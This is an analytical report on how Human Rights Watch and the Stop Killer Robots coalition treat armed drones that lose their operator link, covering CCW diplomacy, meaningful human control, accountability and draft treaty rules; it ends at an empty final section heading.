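# Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots on weapons that lose their communications link

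## The campaigners, and what a weapon can do when its link is lost

Human Rights Watch (HRW), an international organisation that investigates human rights abuses, and Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups that HRW helped to found, want a treaty to prohibit weapons that people cannot meaningfully control. An armed drone's operator may be many kilometres away, watching through its camera and deciding what to strike, and this control depends on a radio link that an enemy can jam. The hard question for the campaigners' position is whether the drone may still attack after jamming cuts the operator off.

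If a weapon may never attack after losing its communications link, an enemy can stop it by jamming the link. If it may always attack, a drone that needed a person's approval while connected can now strike without it. Supporters of more autonomy argue that weapons must be able to act alone because an enemy can cut the link. The war in Ukraine has given this jamming argument much of its force. But attacking without a link could mean flying into a bridge that the operator had already chosen, or it could mean searching for a person to kill.

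### The organisations

HRW had already had success gathering campaign groups around one kind of weapon and pressing governments for a treaty. It chairs two older coalitions, one against landmines and one against cluster munitions, which Stop Killer Robots' *About Us* credits with helping to bring about the 1997 and 2008 treaties banning those weapons. HRW also helped win a ban on blinding laser weapons in 1995, while they were still in development.

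In October 2012 Human Rights Watch (HRW) invited a dozen activists from a handful of organisations to discuss military investment in artificial intelligence, and they agreed to set up a campaign. Mary Wareham recalls in *Passing the Baton* that it started with no funds, staff or website, and that pundits immediately derided its name. She says officials and serving military officers were more welcoming and asked where the campaign had been, though she wrote this on stepping down as its coordinator and may have overstated the welcome. The campaign launched publicly in April 2013, according to HRW's *Shaking the Foundations*.

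On 19 November 2012, between the campaign's founding and its launch, HRW published *Losing Humanity*, a 50-page report arguing that governments should ban fully autonomous weapons before anyone built them. HRW wrote it with the International Human Rights Clinic at Harvard Law School. HRW's *Reviewing the Record* lists nine reports by the two organisations between 2012 and August 2018, on subjects from criminal liability to the precedent of blinding lasers. Bonnie Docherty, the reports' principal author, held posts at both organisations, so HRW's legal reasoning from those years is also the clinic's.

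HRW coordinated the coalition until March 2021, when Wareham handed over to the campaign's own staff. Stop Killer Robots' *Annual Report 2020* (2022) describes the new arrangement, which was guided by Article 36, a British group specialising in weapons law and policy. Mines Action Canada managed the money and personnel until the coalition moved those tasks to its own secretariat in Geneva. The coalition became an active Swiss association in 2025. Wareham counted 172 member organisations in 62 countries at the handover, and the coalition now reports more than 300 in over 75 countries. HRW still sits on the steering committee with Amnesty International and ten others, but HRW and the coalition have spoken separately since 2021, and a coalition statement is not automatically HRW's.

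### The forum, and why one state can stop it

Most of the diplomacy has taken place inside the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols, including one on incendiary weapons and one on blinding lasers. The Arms Control Association's *Conference Makes No Progress on Robotic Weapons* explains that a ban on autonomous weapons would be another such protocol. In November 2013, the 117 states then in the CCW agreed to hold a first meeting of experts on autonomous weapons the following May. The CCW now has 128 states, and a group of governmental experts has done the detailed work.

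The CCW decides by consensus, so a proposal passes if no state objects, and a single objection blocks it. The rule applies at every stage, from the experts' reports to any final treaty. In 2021, according to the Arms Control Association, the expert group reportedly made significant progress towards outlining a ban, but Russia and other opponents then blocked it from submitting a report on its proceedings.

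One argument for working by consensus is that a restriction accepted by every major military power applies to the armies most likely to own the weapon, while a treaty without those powers may not. The drawback is that talks can move only as fast as the most reluctant state allows. Al-Monitor (2026) reported that in March 2026 Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch diplomat who chaired the expert talks, pointed to the difficulty of securing consensus even on non-binding elements. Two years earlier, Stop Killer Robots' *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General* had called for negotiations in a forum where no state could use a veto or consensus rules to block progress. It proposed that the UN General Assembly, where states can vote, should start them.

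The campaign's most recent test was the CCW's Review Conference in November 2026. The expert group had adopted a final text by September. In *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), Human Rights Watch judged the text a sufficient basis for negotiations, though it left out some of the group's progress. Halfway through the conference week, the coalition published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. But the United States and other states opposed a mandate to negotiate a binding ban, according to Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). In the early hours of 21 November, the conference settled for a mandate to begin drafting "an instrument" of unspecified legal force. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this a significant step forward, while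 Stop Killer Robots called it the lowest common denominator.

Drafting is to take two years, according to Blick's *A Genève, 128 Etats posent les bases d'un cadre sur les robots* (2026). This stage also seems to require consensus. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), a second-hand account of the Guardian's reporting, quotes the mandate as "to elaborate by consensus".

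### How a weapon loses its link

A remotely operated weapon needs a two-way link. The operator sends commands to the drone, and the drone sends back pictures and instrument readings. If the return stream fails, the operator can still send orders but has no pictures or readings to guide them. The operator may be able to watch the drone approach something but be unable to turn it away if the outgoing stream fails. Satellite navigation uses a separate signal from a separate source, so a drone that loses contact with its operator can still determine its position, although jammers often target both signals.

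Communications loss has several ordinary causes. Radio signals weaken with distance. In open air, doubling the range leaves a quarter of the power. Hills and buildings block signals, and a small drone that descends towards a target may drop out of its operator's line of sight in the last few seconds. Antennas break and software crashes. An enemy can also jam the link with radio noise, which is a form of electronic warfare. Its effect depends on how strong the noise is compared with the operator's signal at the drone's antenna. An attacking drone usually flies away from its operator and towards the enemy, so the signal tends to get weaker relative to the noise as the drone approaches its target. The link is therefore often weakest near the end of the flight, when the operator may already have found a target and may or may not have ordered the strike.

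The drone's receiver can usually detect only that usable commands have stopped arriving. It may not be able to distinguish a jammer from a hill blocking the signal. So the engineers who write the drone's software, or the unit that sets it up for launch, must decide beforehand what it will do after a given number of seconds without commands. The drone carries out that choice even when nobody can reach it, and the dispute is over how much the choice has to specify.

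### In, on and out of the loop

*Losing Humanity* sorted robotic weapons by the part a person plays in the attack. A weapon with a human in the loop attacks only when a person orders it to. In 2014, HRW gave the example of a South Korean sentry robot on the border with the North that could identify and shoot people but needed a human order to fire. A weapon with a human on the loop selects targets and fires without waiting for an order, while a person supervises and can override it. Some guns that protect ships from incoming missiles can work this way, because a missile leaves too little time for a person to approve each shot. With a human out of the loop, no person plays any part after the weapon is launched. Duck of Minerva, a blog on international politics, credited the report with sharpening a debate that had confused autonomous weapons with drones in general.

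Communications loss affects these arrangements in opposite ways. A weapon with a human in the loop needs an order to attack, so it holds its fire when the link is lost, unless its makers have given it another mode for that situation. A weapon with a human on the loop attacks unless someone overrides it. If the link is lost, no one can override it, and the weapon continues its attack unsupervised, with no change to its software, unless its makers have built in a stop.

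Human Rights Watch's early term, "fully autonomous weapon", meant a weapon that selects and engages targets without meaningful human control, including one with a supervisor whose role was too limited to count. Meaningful human control is, roughly, enough understanding, judgement and power to limit or stop an attack. The current term, "autonomous weapon", is broader. In the coalition's 2024 submission, it covers any system that can apply force without direct human approval for some period after a person activates it, and in which sensor processing determines the exact object, time and place. HRW's *Killer Robots* uses a similar definition and accepts that some such systems have existed for years, within limits on their type, duration, area and surroundings. A weapon can therefore be autonomous in this broader sense and still be under meaningful human control.

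### Distinction and proportionality

Two rules of war determine whether an attack on a particular target is lawful, and they apply whatever weapon an army uses. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at enemy fighters and at objects that serve the enemy's military effort, such as tanks or ammunition stores. They may not target civilians who are not taking a direct part in the fighting, or soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight. Tanks are easier to identify than fighters, because a man carrying a rifle could be a soldier, a policeman or a farmer.

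Proportionality applies once the target is a lawful one. It forbids an attack if the civilian harm that the attacker expects would be excessive compared with the concrete military gain. The law supplies no exchange rate between the two. Destroying a truck full of shells might justify some risk to a nearby house, and destroying an empty truck might justify much less. (In policing the same word has a different meaning, the matching of force to the threat a person poses, and HRW uses it in that sense in *Shaking the Foundations*.)

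Both judgements can go out of date. A truck that was alone on the road when the operator last saw it may be beside a bus two minutes later. An operator with a working link can see the bus and call off the attack, but if the link is lost, any change of plan has to come from the software.

### Five things a drone can do on its own

Makers can build an armed drone to do any of five things if it loses the link to its operator after launch.

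1. Abort. The drone flies home, lands where it is or destroys itself, and attacks nothing. Flying home takes some means of navigation, so a drone that has also lost its satellite signal may have to land or self-destruct.

2. Strike a fixed point that a person chose. Before the link failed, somebody entered the position of a bridge or a depot. The drone flies there and detonates. It has no need to recognise anything, and it will hit whatever is at that spot when it arrives.

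3. Keep following one vehicle that a person picked. The operator marked a particular tank on the screen, and onboard software holds on to that tank in the camera image and steers towards it as it moves. A person chose the object, but the place and moment of impact depend on where the tank goes. If it passes under trees, the software has to match whatever comes out the other side with what went in, and it may pick up a different vehicle.

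4. Search a limited area, for a limited time, for a type of vehicle. Say the area is 2 km by 2 km, the time is 20 minutes and the type is a tank. A person set all of these, but nobody has seen the particular vehicle that the drone will hit. The software compares what the camera shows with its model of a tank and attacks a match. A vehicle moving at 60 km/h crosses the square in two minutes, so the traffic inside it can change many times over before the search ends. If the time runs out without a match, the drone aborts as in case 1.

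5. Search for people, or search without such limits. A drone that looks for human beings belongs here even if it has a boundary and a clock. So does a drone that looks only for vehicles but has no firm limit on where it may go or how long it may keep looking.

The figures in case 4 are illustrative and do not describe a real drone. Cases 2 and 3 are forms of last-stage guidance, in which onboard software steers the drone to a target a person has already chosen.

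A single drone may be capable of several of these. One that loses sight of its tank in case 3 could break off its attack, which is case 1, or look for another tank nearby, which is case 4 if the search has limits and case 5 if it has none. The drone might use the same camera and processor in each case, with only a software setting changed.

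## Why HRW says a human must control each attack

From the start, HRW's term "fully autonomous weapon" included weapons with only token supervision, because HRW did not consider a supervisor's presence proof of control. One person watching dozens of drones cannot weigh each strike, and *Losing Humanity* warned that a swarm could be "de facto" out of the loop. HRW also cited the roboticist Noel Sharkey, who took the phrase "deep mission" to mean one beyond a remote pilot's reach. A jammed drone that keeps choosing targets also fits HRW's definition of a fully autonomous weapon, because its operator cannot control what it hits, even if they are still at the screen and perhaps still formally responsible for it.

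### What counts as control

Article 36, the weapons-law group, coined the phrase "meaningful human control over individual attacks". In a paper for the CCW's April 2016 meeting, the group derived the idea from two claims: that people broadly reject a machine applying force without any human control, and that somebody who presses "fire" because a computer prompts them, without understanding the situation, does not really control the weapon. When critics called "meaningful" vague, the group replied that "appropriate" or "effective" would be just as vague until states agreed what the control had to include.

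HRW and the Harvard clinic (IHRC) took up the phrase in *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016), a memorandum to diplomats for the same meeting. They define it as control over selecting and engaging targets, which a person must exercise over each attack and not merely over the operation as a whole. For support they cite a case from a different branch of law. In 1986 the International Court of Justice declined to hold the United States responsible for abuses by the contra rebels it had armed and financed in Nicaragua, because the United States had not had effective control of the operations in question. The analogy is loose, since the court was deciding when a state is responsible for other people's acts, but the case does at least give the distinction between overall support and control of a specific operation some basis in law.

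Article 36 named four elements of control. HRW's fullest recent statement, *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), groups the components of control as decision-making, technological or operational. The two lists overlap, and most of their items do not depend on a communications link.

| Component of control | When a person acts on it | Does it need a live link? |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable, reliable technology that its users understand | Before launch | No |
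| Accurate information about the aim, the weapon and the surroundings | Before launch | No, but the information ages and the operator may have no other way to refresh it |
| Limits on area, duration and types of target | Before launch | No |
| An informed decision to attack | At or before the attack | Only if the decision comes after launch |
| Ability to intervene | During the flight | Yes |
| Accountability | Before and after | No |

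Article 36's definition of reliability includes failing "without causing outcomes that should be avoided". How a drone behaves after it loses communications is therefore part of the test of control, and engineers can decide that behaviour before the drone flies.

It is less clear whether every weapon must let people intervene after launch, the one component of human control that jamming always removes. Human Rights Watch and IHRC wrote that control gives people the potential to intervene if a weapon malfunctions or someone hacks it. Article 36 wrote more cautiously that a system that operates for a longer period may need some capacity for timely intervention. Nobody can call back an artillery shell, so it would be strange to require an unbroken link for every weapon.

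### The argument, step by step

HRW spread its case over several papers. The fullest version is Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* (2016), in which HRW and the clinic answered 16 contentions by their critics. Applied to a weapon that has lost its link, the argument runs like this:

1. An attack is lawful only if somebody judges distinction and proportionality by the conditions at the time.
2. A weapon that picks its own target without a link has no such human judgement behind it, and its software cannot supply a substitute.
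3. The commander's earlier decision to deploy the weapon does not fill the gap, because deploying is not attacking.
4. If the attack turns out to be unlawful, no court could fairly hold anybody responsible.
5. Machines should not decide to kill people in any case, however good at it they become.
6. Limits on where and when armies may use such weapons would not hold, so states should ban them.

The claim about software and the forecast about limits are empirical, so evidence since 2016 could weaken them. Engineering results would not affect the claim that machines should not decide to kill, because that claim is moral.

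### Can a commander judge the attack at launch?

Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, two American military lawyers, defended autonomous weapons in *Out of the Loop* (2013). They argued that a commander who understands what a weapon will do, and where, can apply the law when launching it, and that the law does not require another human decision later. Armies already use long-range missiles this way, and some fly for an hour or more towards a target that nobody can change.

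Human Rights Watch answered that proportionality depends on conditions when the weapon strikes. A commander who judges it at launch has to rely on the programmer's and manufacturer's predictions of how the weapon will behave in circumstances none of them has seen. This is a good answer when the weapon searches for its own target, but a weak one when a person has already chosen a bridge or a particular tank. In that case the commander is in much the same position as a missile crew, and HRW does not propose to ban missiles.

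HRW then wrote that the proper question is whether the weapon itself made a reasonable targeting determination at the time of its strike. I think this weakens HRW's case, because it treats the machine as the commander and then faults it for lacking a commander's judgement. Article 36 had warned against treating machines this way. It argued that machines run a process rather than apply the law, and that a human commander has to anticipate the results when assessing whether a planned attack is legal. Schmitt and Thurnher could agree with the argument up to this point.

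The disagreement is over how much a commander can approve at once. The law of war attaches its duties to "an attack", and Article 36 accepts that one attack may involve several explosions and targets. But an attack must have some boundary in space and time. Otherwise, a commander could approve a whole campaign by weighing its overall expected harm against its expected gain, and no one would separately judge the unlawful strikes within it. Article 36 therefore concludes that a machine may not go from one attack to the next without a new human decision. In its example, striking each of a group of armoured vehicles may be reasonable if they are in a bounded area that the commander knows about. If the same vehicles are spread over a wider area, at some point the commander no longer knows enough to judge. Article 36 concedes that the law does not specify that point.

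For a drone without a link, HRW's distinction between deploying and attacking is one of degree. The two are nearly the same act when the weapon flies for a minute towards a tank in open ground. The difference grows with the area the weapon covers and the time it flies.

### The American rule for a lost link

The United States prefers to speak of human "judgment" over the use of force. Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise appropriate levels of it. Human Rights Watch and IHRC thought "judgment" and "control" expressed much the same idea, except that "control" is more likely to secure a power to reverse the machine's decision. Israel argued that human judgment already enters at the design, testing and deployment stages, so a requirement of meaningful human control would be unnecessary. The choice of term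 matters more when the link is jammed, because a commander can finish judging before launch but needs the link to reverse the machine's decision afterwards.

The 2012 directive had a rule on lost communications for semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms. These weapons engage only targets a person has selected. If communications degraded or failed, such a weapon was not allowed to select new targets by itself, but it could still attack individual targets or specific target groups that an authorised operator had already chosen. A drone could therefore finish its strike on a selected tank but not look for another one. The rule did not cover weapons that officials had approved as autonomous, which went through a separate senior review. The 2023 revision requires weapons to complete an engagement within the time and area that the commander intended. A weapon that cannot do so must break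 off the engagement or get further input from the operator, and without a link it can only break off.

HRW and the clinic reviewed the Pentagon's directive in April 2013. They welcomed it as, in effect, the world's first moratorium on lethal fully autonomous weapons, but objected that senior officials could waive it and that it would last ten years at most.

### What software can judge

In 2016 HRW based much of its case on what machines could not do. Telling a fighter from a civilian, or from a soldier who is trying to surrender, can depend on tone of voice, facial expression and body language. HRW thought it "not credible to assume a solution will be found". Proportionality seemed even harder to judge, because the military gain varies from case to case and the weapon would have to weigh it against civilian harm as a reasonable commander would. Even one of the critics thought machines were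 unlikely to be able to assess military advantage robustly any time soon, and maintained only that algorithms for doing so were possible in theory.

A forecast that software will never manage something is a poor basis for a treaty, and this one is weaker now than in 2016, because AI models interpret images, speech and context far better than anything available then. In 2025 Human Rights Watch still found it "implausible" that autonomous weapons could ever carry out these tasks. Part of its evidence was from 2018, when commercial systems misjudged the gender of darker-skinned women more than 20 or 34 per cent of the time, depending on the system, against 0.8 per cent at worst for light-skinned men. Those figures don't show how well current models perform. Many remote operators would also fail HRW's standard, because they can't hear a person's tone of voice through a drone's camera.

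Even so, a jammed drone may not be able to do the job. The most capable models run in data centres, and a drone that has lost all its links can't reach them. It has only whatever model fits on its own processor, and a camera that the enemy is trying to fool. More training data may not help either. HRW describes a test in which a model would have used force against a person travelling backwards in a wheelchair, because it predicted that the wheelchair would move forwards. Training the model on more data only increased its confidence.

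HRW's newer argument about testing seems better to me. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) covers AI that helps people choose targets, not autonomous weapons, but its reasoning applies to both. To limit a weapon's effects, an attacker has to foresee them. Simulations and trials give only a partial picture of how an AI system fails, and data from one war may be wrong for the next. An operator with a working link might catch an error that the trials missed, but after communications loss the attacker has only the trials to rely on. Better testing could answer this objection, at least for distinctive targets in places with few civilians, so the objection supports strict conditions more clearly than a permanent ban.

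### Who answers for the attack

HRW and the clinic devoted a report to this problem, *Mind the Gap* (2015), and their argument has changed little since. A weapon cannot commit a crime, because it has no intent, and punishing it would be pointless. The commander did not order the particular strike. Command responsibility, the doctrine that makes superiors liable for their subordinates' crimes, applies only if they knew or should have known of the crime and failed to prevent or punish it. HRW says that even a commander who knew an unlawful act was possible might be unable to prevent it "if communications had broken down". Programmers and manufacturers may not have foreseen the act. Victims who sue face the cost of expert evidence and, in the United States, the immunity of the government and many of its contractors.

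The critics reply that someone can be responsible for an engagement without controlling it. I think they have the stronger argument on communications loss. Jamming is foreseeable. Somebody decided what the drone would do if it was jammed, and somebody launched it knowing that setting. Asking whether the commander could have stopped the weapon at the last moment overlooks these earlier decisions, which a court can examine.

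HRW's argument is stronger on what a prosecutor could prove. A commander who sends out a drone to kill civilians is guilty on any view, but one who accepts a poorly understood risk and misjudges it may have committed no war crime. This gap in accountability already exists when ordinary weapons malfunction, but a weapon that chooses its own targets would probably widen it. Human Rights Watch and IHRC also proposed a remedy. If the law required meaningful human control, a court could convict a commander for using a weapon without it, even if the attack was otherwise lawful. A rule limiting what drones may do after losing their link would close the gap in the same way, so the accountability argument does not by itself favour a complete ban.

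### The moral objection

Human Rights Watch says its dignity objection would apply even if autonomous weapons made no errors, because it concerns how a machine comes to kill someone. Software cannot understand what a life is worth, and it selects people by matching them to stored data such as weight, heat or sound. Some critics say that robots would at least be free of fear and anger. In 2016, HRW granted that this point had some merit but answered that robots would also lack most people's reluctance to kill. Soldiers sometimes refuse to fire on their own people, and an abusive leader with robots would not have to worry about such refusals.

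Anyone who cares chiefly about how many people die will find this objection hard to accept. If a machine killed half as many civilians as soldiers do in the same fighting, the objection would still rule out using it, yet the additional civilians killed by soldiers have dignity too. HRW doubts that such a machine is possible, but it intends its argument to hold even if one is. Christof Heyns, then the UN's investigator on unlawful killings, accepted that if the weapons are morally unacceptable, no level of technical competence can justify deploying them.

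HRW bases its legal objection on the Martens Clause, a provision in the law of war. Where no treaty covers a case, the clause keeps people under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Critics read it as a failsafe for rare gaps in the law. HRW treats it as a standard for judging new weapons and cites opinion surveys as evidence of the public conscience. In a 2015 survey, 56 per cent of 1,002 people from 54 countries opposed the weapons. I would not put much weight on this survey, because it had an average of fewer than 19 respondents per country and predates Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine by seven years.

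The dignity objection depends less on the communications link than on whether a person decided to attack. A drone that selects and kills a person without an operator's decision offends against dignity just as much when the operator is watching over a perfect connection. If a person has chosen a tank as the target and software steers the drone through the last few hundred metres of jamming, a person did make the decision. A drone that searches for tanks is harder to judge. HRW's separate call to prohibit weapons that target people does not cover it, though there are people inside the tank.

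### A ban, or limits

Some critics wanted to allow the weapons only where they could do little harm to civilians. They suggested striking isolated targets in deserts, using robotic submarines and intercepting rockets. Human Rights Watch replied by citing the history of cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area. Defenders of cluster munitions used to say that an army could lawfully fire them at a lone military target in an empty desert, but armies fired them into populated areas of Iraq in 2003 and Lebanon in 2006.

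This is a fairly good prediction about how armies behave. A drone's software can enforce a boundary and a time limit, which a cluster bomb cannot do. But whoever sets the boundary can widen it, and a unit that is losing most of its drones to jamming has a strong reason to. HRW also argued that a complete ban would be easier to enforce than a set of conditions and would stigmatize the weapon more. Still, the critics were right that surroundings matter. Article 36, a founder of the same campaign, accepted that a commander may understand a large area of sea better than a smaller area of land.

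HRW has since accepted limits on some autonomous weapons. In 2025 it called for a ban on those that inherently operate without meaningful human control or that target people, and for regulation of the rest. The change is partly in terminology, because "autonomous weapon" covers more than "fully autonomous weapon" did. But the regulations HRW suggests include limits on area, time and type of target, which are similar to the conditions it dismissed in 2016.

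The law on mines, which Human Rights Watch and IHRC cite in favour of a ban, has precedents for both approaches. The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty prohibits antipersonnel mines that the victim sets off, but not those that a soldier detonates by remote control. A 1907 convention allowed navies to lay unanchored contact mines only if the mines became harmless within an hour after the person who laid them ceased to control them.

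## What the proposed treaty would forbid after a link is lost

In the treaty that HRW and Stop Killer Robots propose, general clauses determine whether a drone may still attack after losing its link, and the campaigners have rewritten those clauses several times. The treaty sets no deadline like the 1907 one for drifting mines.

### From a complete ban to a ban with rules

Human Rights Watch demanded a complete ban on fully autonomous weapons in 2012 and again in 2016 (Human Rights Watch 2016). The ban would make weapons without meaningful human control illegal, but the demand settled little about jamming because it did not specify what soldiers had to do to keep control of the weapons that stayed legal.

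In November 2019, Bonnie Docherty of HRW and her Harvard law students drafted Stop Killer Robots' *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons*, which proposes a treaty covering every weapon that picks its target by processing sensor data. Governments would accept a general duty to maintain meaningful human control over the use of force, in policing as well as in war. They would ban weapons that by their nature lack such control. For all other weapons the treaty covers, they would accept "positive obligations", which might require operators to understand a weapon before activating it, or to keep it within a set area and period.

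The drafters still meant this as a ban, since the rules would make it illegal to use a controllable weapon as a fully autonomous one. In *Stopping Killer Robots* (2020), Human Rights Watch was still urging all countries to ban fully autonomous weapons. But some weapons that pick their own targets would now be lawful. In *Key Elements of a Treaty on Fully Autonomous Weapons*, a companion question-and-answer paper from February 2020, Docherty named two that the treaty would probably not restrict: Iron Dome, Israel's rocket interceptor, and Phalanx, an American gun system that shoots down missiles. Both work within tight limits in fairly controlled surroundings, target munitions, not people, and let a person override them.

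Other parts of the proposal became stricter in those three months. In November the treaty "could" prohibit weapons that select people as targets, but by February the proposal included that prohibition. Docherty also gave weapons that apply force based on machine learning as an example of systems too complex for their users to understand. Taken literally, the example would extend the ban to almost any drone whose software was trained on pictures to recognize tanks. The coalition's current policy does not include the example.

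*Stopping Killer Robots*, Stop Killer Robots' November 2021 guide for policy makers, describes a weapon as uncontrollable if nobody can limit where and how long it operates, or if nobody can predict or understand what will trigger it. In its 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, Stop Killer Robots made it a requirement that users be able to limit where and how long a weapon operates. It also called for a treaty to ban any weapon whose "technical configuration or environment of use" prevents the user from meeting the requirements for control. Heavy jamming is arguably such an environment, though the submission does not mention jamming.

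In a separate submission, Human Rights Watch (2024) described the Stop Killer Robots coalition's aim as a treaty to "prohibit and restrict" autonomous weapons. The coalition's brief for UN consultations in May 2025, *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), kept both prohibitions and again asked for limits on area and duration.

### Why a lost link is not the test

Stop Killer Robots' current policy would let an autonomous weapon apply force for some period after activation "without additional human approval". It would ban weapons that target people, weapons whose "location or duration" of functioning nobody can limit, and weapons whose mission parameters could change during an operation without human approval. A drone lawfully searching for tanks inside a boundary would therefore not become illegal just because a jammer cut its communications link.

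A rule based only on the communications link would work badly. It would forbid a drone from attacking after its radio failed but allow an otherwise identical drone that never had a radio to attack. Manufacturers could comply by leaving out the radio, which would remove the operator's only means of calling off an attack.

The policy is harder to reconcile with the 2016 memorandum, in which Human Rights Watch and IHRC wanted people to control the selection and engagement of targets in each attack. If a drone searches four square kilometres for any tank, no person selects the particular tank. The search therefore lacks the required control on a strict reading of the 2016 wording, yet the current policy would permit it under certain conditions.

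The two positions are compatible only if sending the drone into that square counts as a single attack, which the commander has judged as a whole. Article 36's account of the law permits this reading, which is reasonable for a drone with one warhead, since it can strike only once. The reading is less convincing for a drone that carries several bombs, or for fifty drones launched together. The coalition's lists of limits include time, space and type of target but not the number of strikes. A cap on strikes per human approval would bring the current policy much closer to HRW's 2016 position.

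### The five cases under the current policy

The table applies the current policy to the five things a drone can do after it loses its link. The classification is this report's interpretation of the policy's wording, not the coalition's own.

| What the drone does | Status | What decides it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Aborts | Outside the scope | The treaty covers force against a target, and the drone uses none |
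| 2. Strikes a fixed point | Outside the scope | A person set the place, so sensor processing did not determine it |
| 3. Keeps following a chosen vehicle | Unclear, regulated at most | A person chose the object, but sensor processing determines the exact time and place |
| 4. Searches a limited area, for a limited time, for a type of vehicle | Regulated, or prohibited if the limits fail | The user must be able to limit location and duration |
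| 5. Searches for people, or without limits | Prohibited | The bans on targeting humans and on weapons whose location or duration nobody can limit |

The proposed treaty was clearer about Case 3 in 2019. It then covered weapons for which sensor processing determined "the object to be attacked", so it did not cover a weapon attacking a tank that the operator had marked on the screen. The later definition adds the exact time and place of the attack, which the software does determine as the tank moves. It joins object, time and place with "and", which suggests that it covers a weapon only if sensor processing determines all three. But it also refers broadly to weapons that apply force based on sensor inputs "rather than an immediate human command", which could include the weapon in Case 3.

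The answer matters far more when the target is a person than when it is a tank. If an operator marks a soldier and software follows him through jamming, the drone is either outside the treaty or banned outright. For a drone attacking a tank, the treaty would at most impose rules that a competent crew could meet. In the 2025 brief, Stop Killer Robots counts a weapon as anti-personnel if signs of "a particular individual" trigger it, which suggests that the drone following the soldier would be banned. Diplomats would need to settle this in the definition.

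Case 4 depends on whether the drone's time and area limits still work under jamming. The time limit needs only an onboard clock, but the area limit requires the drone to know its own position, and jamming can disrupt that too. A drone flying at 100 km/h covers about 33 km in 20 minutes, so with bad position data it could end up far outside a square two kilometres wide. Under the 2024 wording, the same drone might be lawful in a sector with little jamming and prohibited in a heavily jammed one. A drone that navigates by comparing the ground below with a stored map would be less exposed to this problem.

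The 2024 submission also calls for users to understand an attack's effects afterwards and be able to explain them. An operator whose screen went blank two minutes before the strike may not know what the drone hit, and the explosion probably destroyed the drone's recording. A second drone could film the result if its pictures get through.

A drone may also change mode when it is jammed. Suppose an operator must approve each strike while the link works, but the software starts searching for tanks by itself once the link fails. The mission has then changed without anyone approving the change at that moment. If the commander chose this fallback before launch and set its area, time and type of target, the approval arguably came in advance and the drone belongs in case 4. If the software sets the new search area itself, the clause on changing parameters would prohibit this. The policy leaves open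 whether approval before launch counts, which could decide whether a drone with such a fallback is legal.

### No duty to abort

None of these proposals requires a weapon to abort when its link fails, or a person to be able to intervene throughout its flight. Docherty came closest in 2020, when she listed the ability to intervene after activation among the technological components of control, so that operators could "redirect or abort an attack" if civilians entered the area or soldiers surrendered. But the 2019 paper had said that each component could enhance control but was not sufficient alone, and had left open which ones a treaty should make compulsory. The 2024 and 2025 papers do not list intervention among their requirements. The Pentagon's 2012 directive was more specific about lost links than the campaigners' treaty, because it barred semi-autonomous weapons from selecting new targets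 after losing communications.

The 2019 list included a limit on the time between a person's legal assessment and the weapon's use of force, which would suit jamming better than a limit on the length of the mission. A drone can track the time since its operator last saw the scene and break off when that time reaches the limit. A 20-minute limit on the mission would still let a drone strike in the nineteenth minute based on what its operator saw in the first. HRW and the clinic repeated the proposal for a limit on time since assessment in *New Weapons, Proven Precedent* (2020), but the coalition's later summaries refer only to time and space in general. That proposal could be a starting point for a modern counterpart to the 1907 deadline.

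Elsewhere, Stop Killer Robots cites jamming as a reason to oppose autonomous weapons. It warns that they depend on wireless communications, which an enemy can jam or spoof (imitate with false signals), and that this could make them inoperable or corrupt their programming. Spoofing is a fair concern for any drone that relies on outside signals. The jamming argument applies better to remotely piloted drones, because jamming the operator's link does not stop a weapon that can finish its attack alone.

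### Checking a software setting

Even a well-drafted limit would be hard to verify, so an army that kept to it would have to trust its enemy to do so too. An inspector can see a tripwire on a mine, but a drone set to search four square kilometres for 20 minutes can look the same as one set to search 400 square kilometres for two hours. The difference may be a few numbers in the software. A unit can change those numbers after the inspector leaves, and a software update could change them on thousands of drones overnight.

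Docherty proposed that states report on their compliance, meet regularly, accept "rigorous verification measures" and pass national laws with criminal penalties. She also repeated HRW's argument that clear prohibitions are easier to enforce. The 2020 HRW report left the details of verification out of its scope but pointed to precedents in other treaties.

The argument about clear prohibitions is of limited help here because Docherty's first ban applies only to weapons that are uncontrollable by design. A drone with an adjustable boundary is controllable by design, so it comes under the rules on use, which are harder for outsiders to monitor.

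The campaigners have a better answer to the objection about software changes, at least legally. In the 2025 brief, Stop Killer Robots says that autonomous weapons are not a class of hardware, as landmines are, and that any system can be one if it is "set to function in this way". A unit that removes a drone's boundary has therefore made a prohibited weapon, whatever the manufacturer intended. This definition closes the legal loophole, but it does not help anyone detect the change.

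Docherty proposed that the treaty ban research on dual-use technology only if the technology could be used solely in fully autonomous weapons, or if its developers explicitly intended it for them. The treaty would also ban building a weapon that lacks meaningful human control, even from ordinary components. HRW and the clinic cite the Chemical Weapons Convention, which prohibits toxic chemicals as weapons and protects peaceful trade in them. The convention is a precedent for distinguishing between uses but not for enforcing the distinction, because inspectors can take samples at a chemical plant, while deleted software may leave nothing to sample.

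In *Box IV* (2026), a statement on the UN draft, Stop Killer Robots warned that realistic simulations can indicate how a weapon will behave only for simpler, deterministic weapons. More complex ones "could not reliably be tested in this way", and the coalition believes that many of these could never be under meaningful human control. A foreign inspector is unlikely to be able to establish what a drone will do if its own makers cannot.

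Still, most rules of war work without inspections. Investigators look at what an artillery crew did after an attack, rather than checking in advance that it will spare civilians. They could check compliance with limits on drones the same way, using wreckage, launch records and the settings that a commander approved. This would restrain governments that worry about prosecution or their reputation, but would do little to restrain others.

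### What states agreed in 2026

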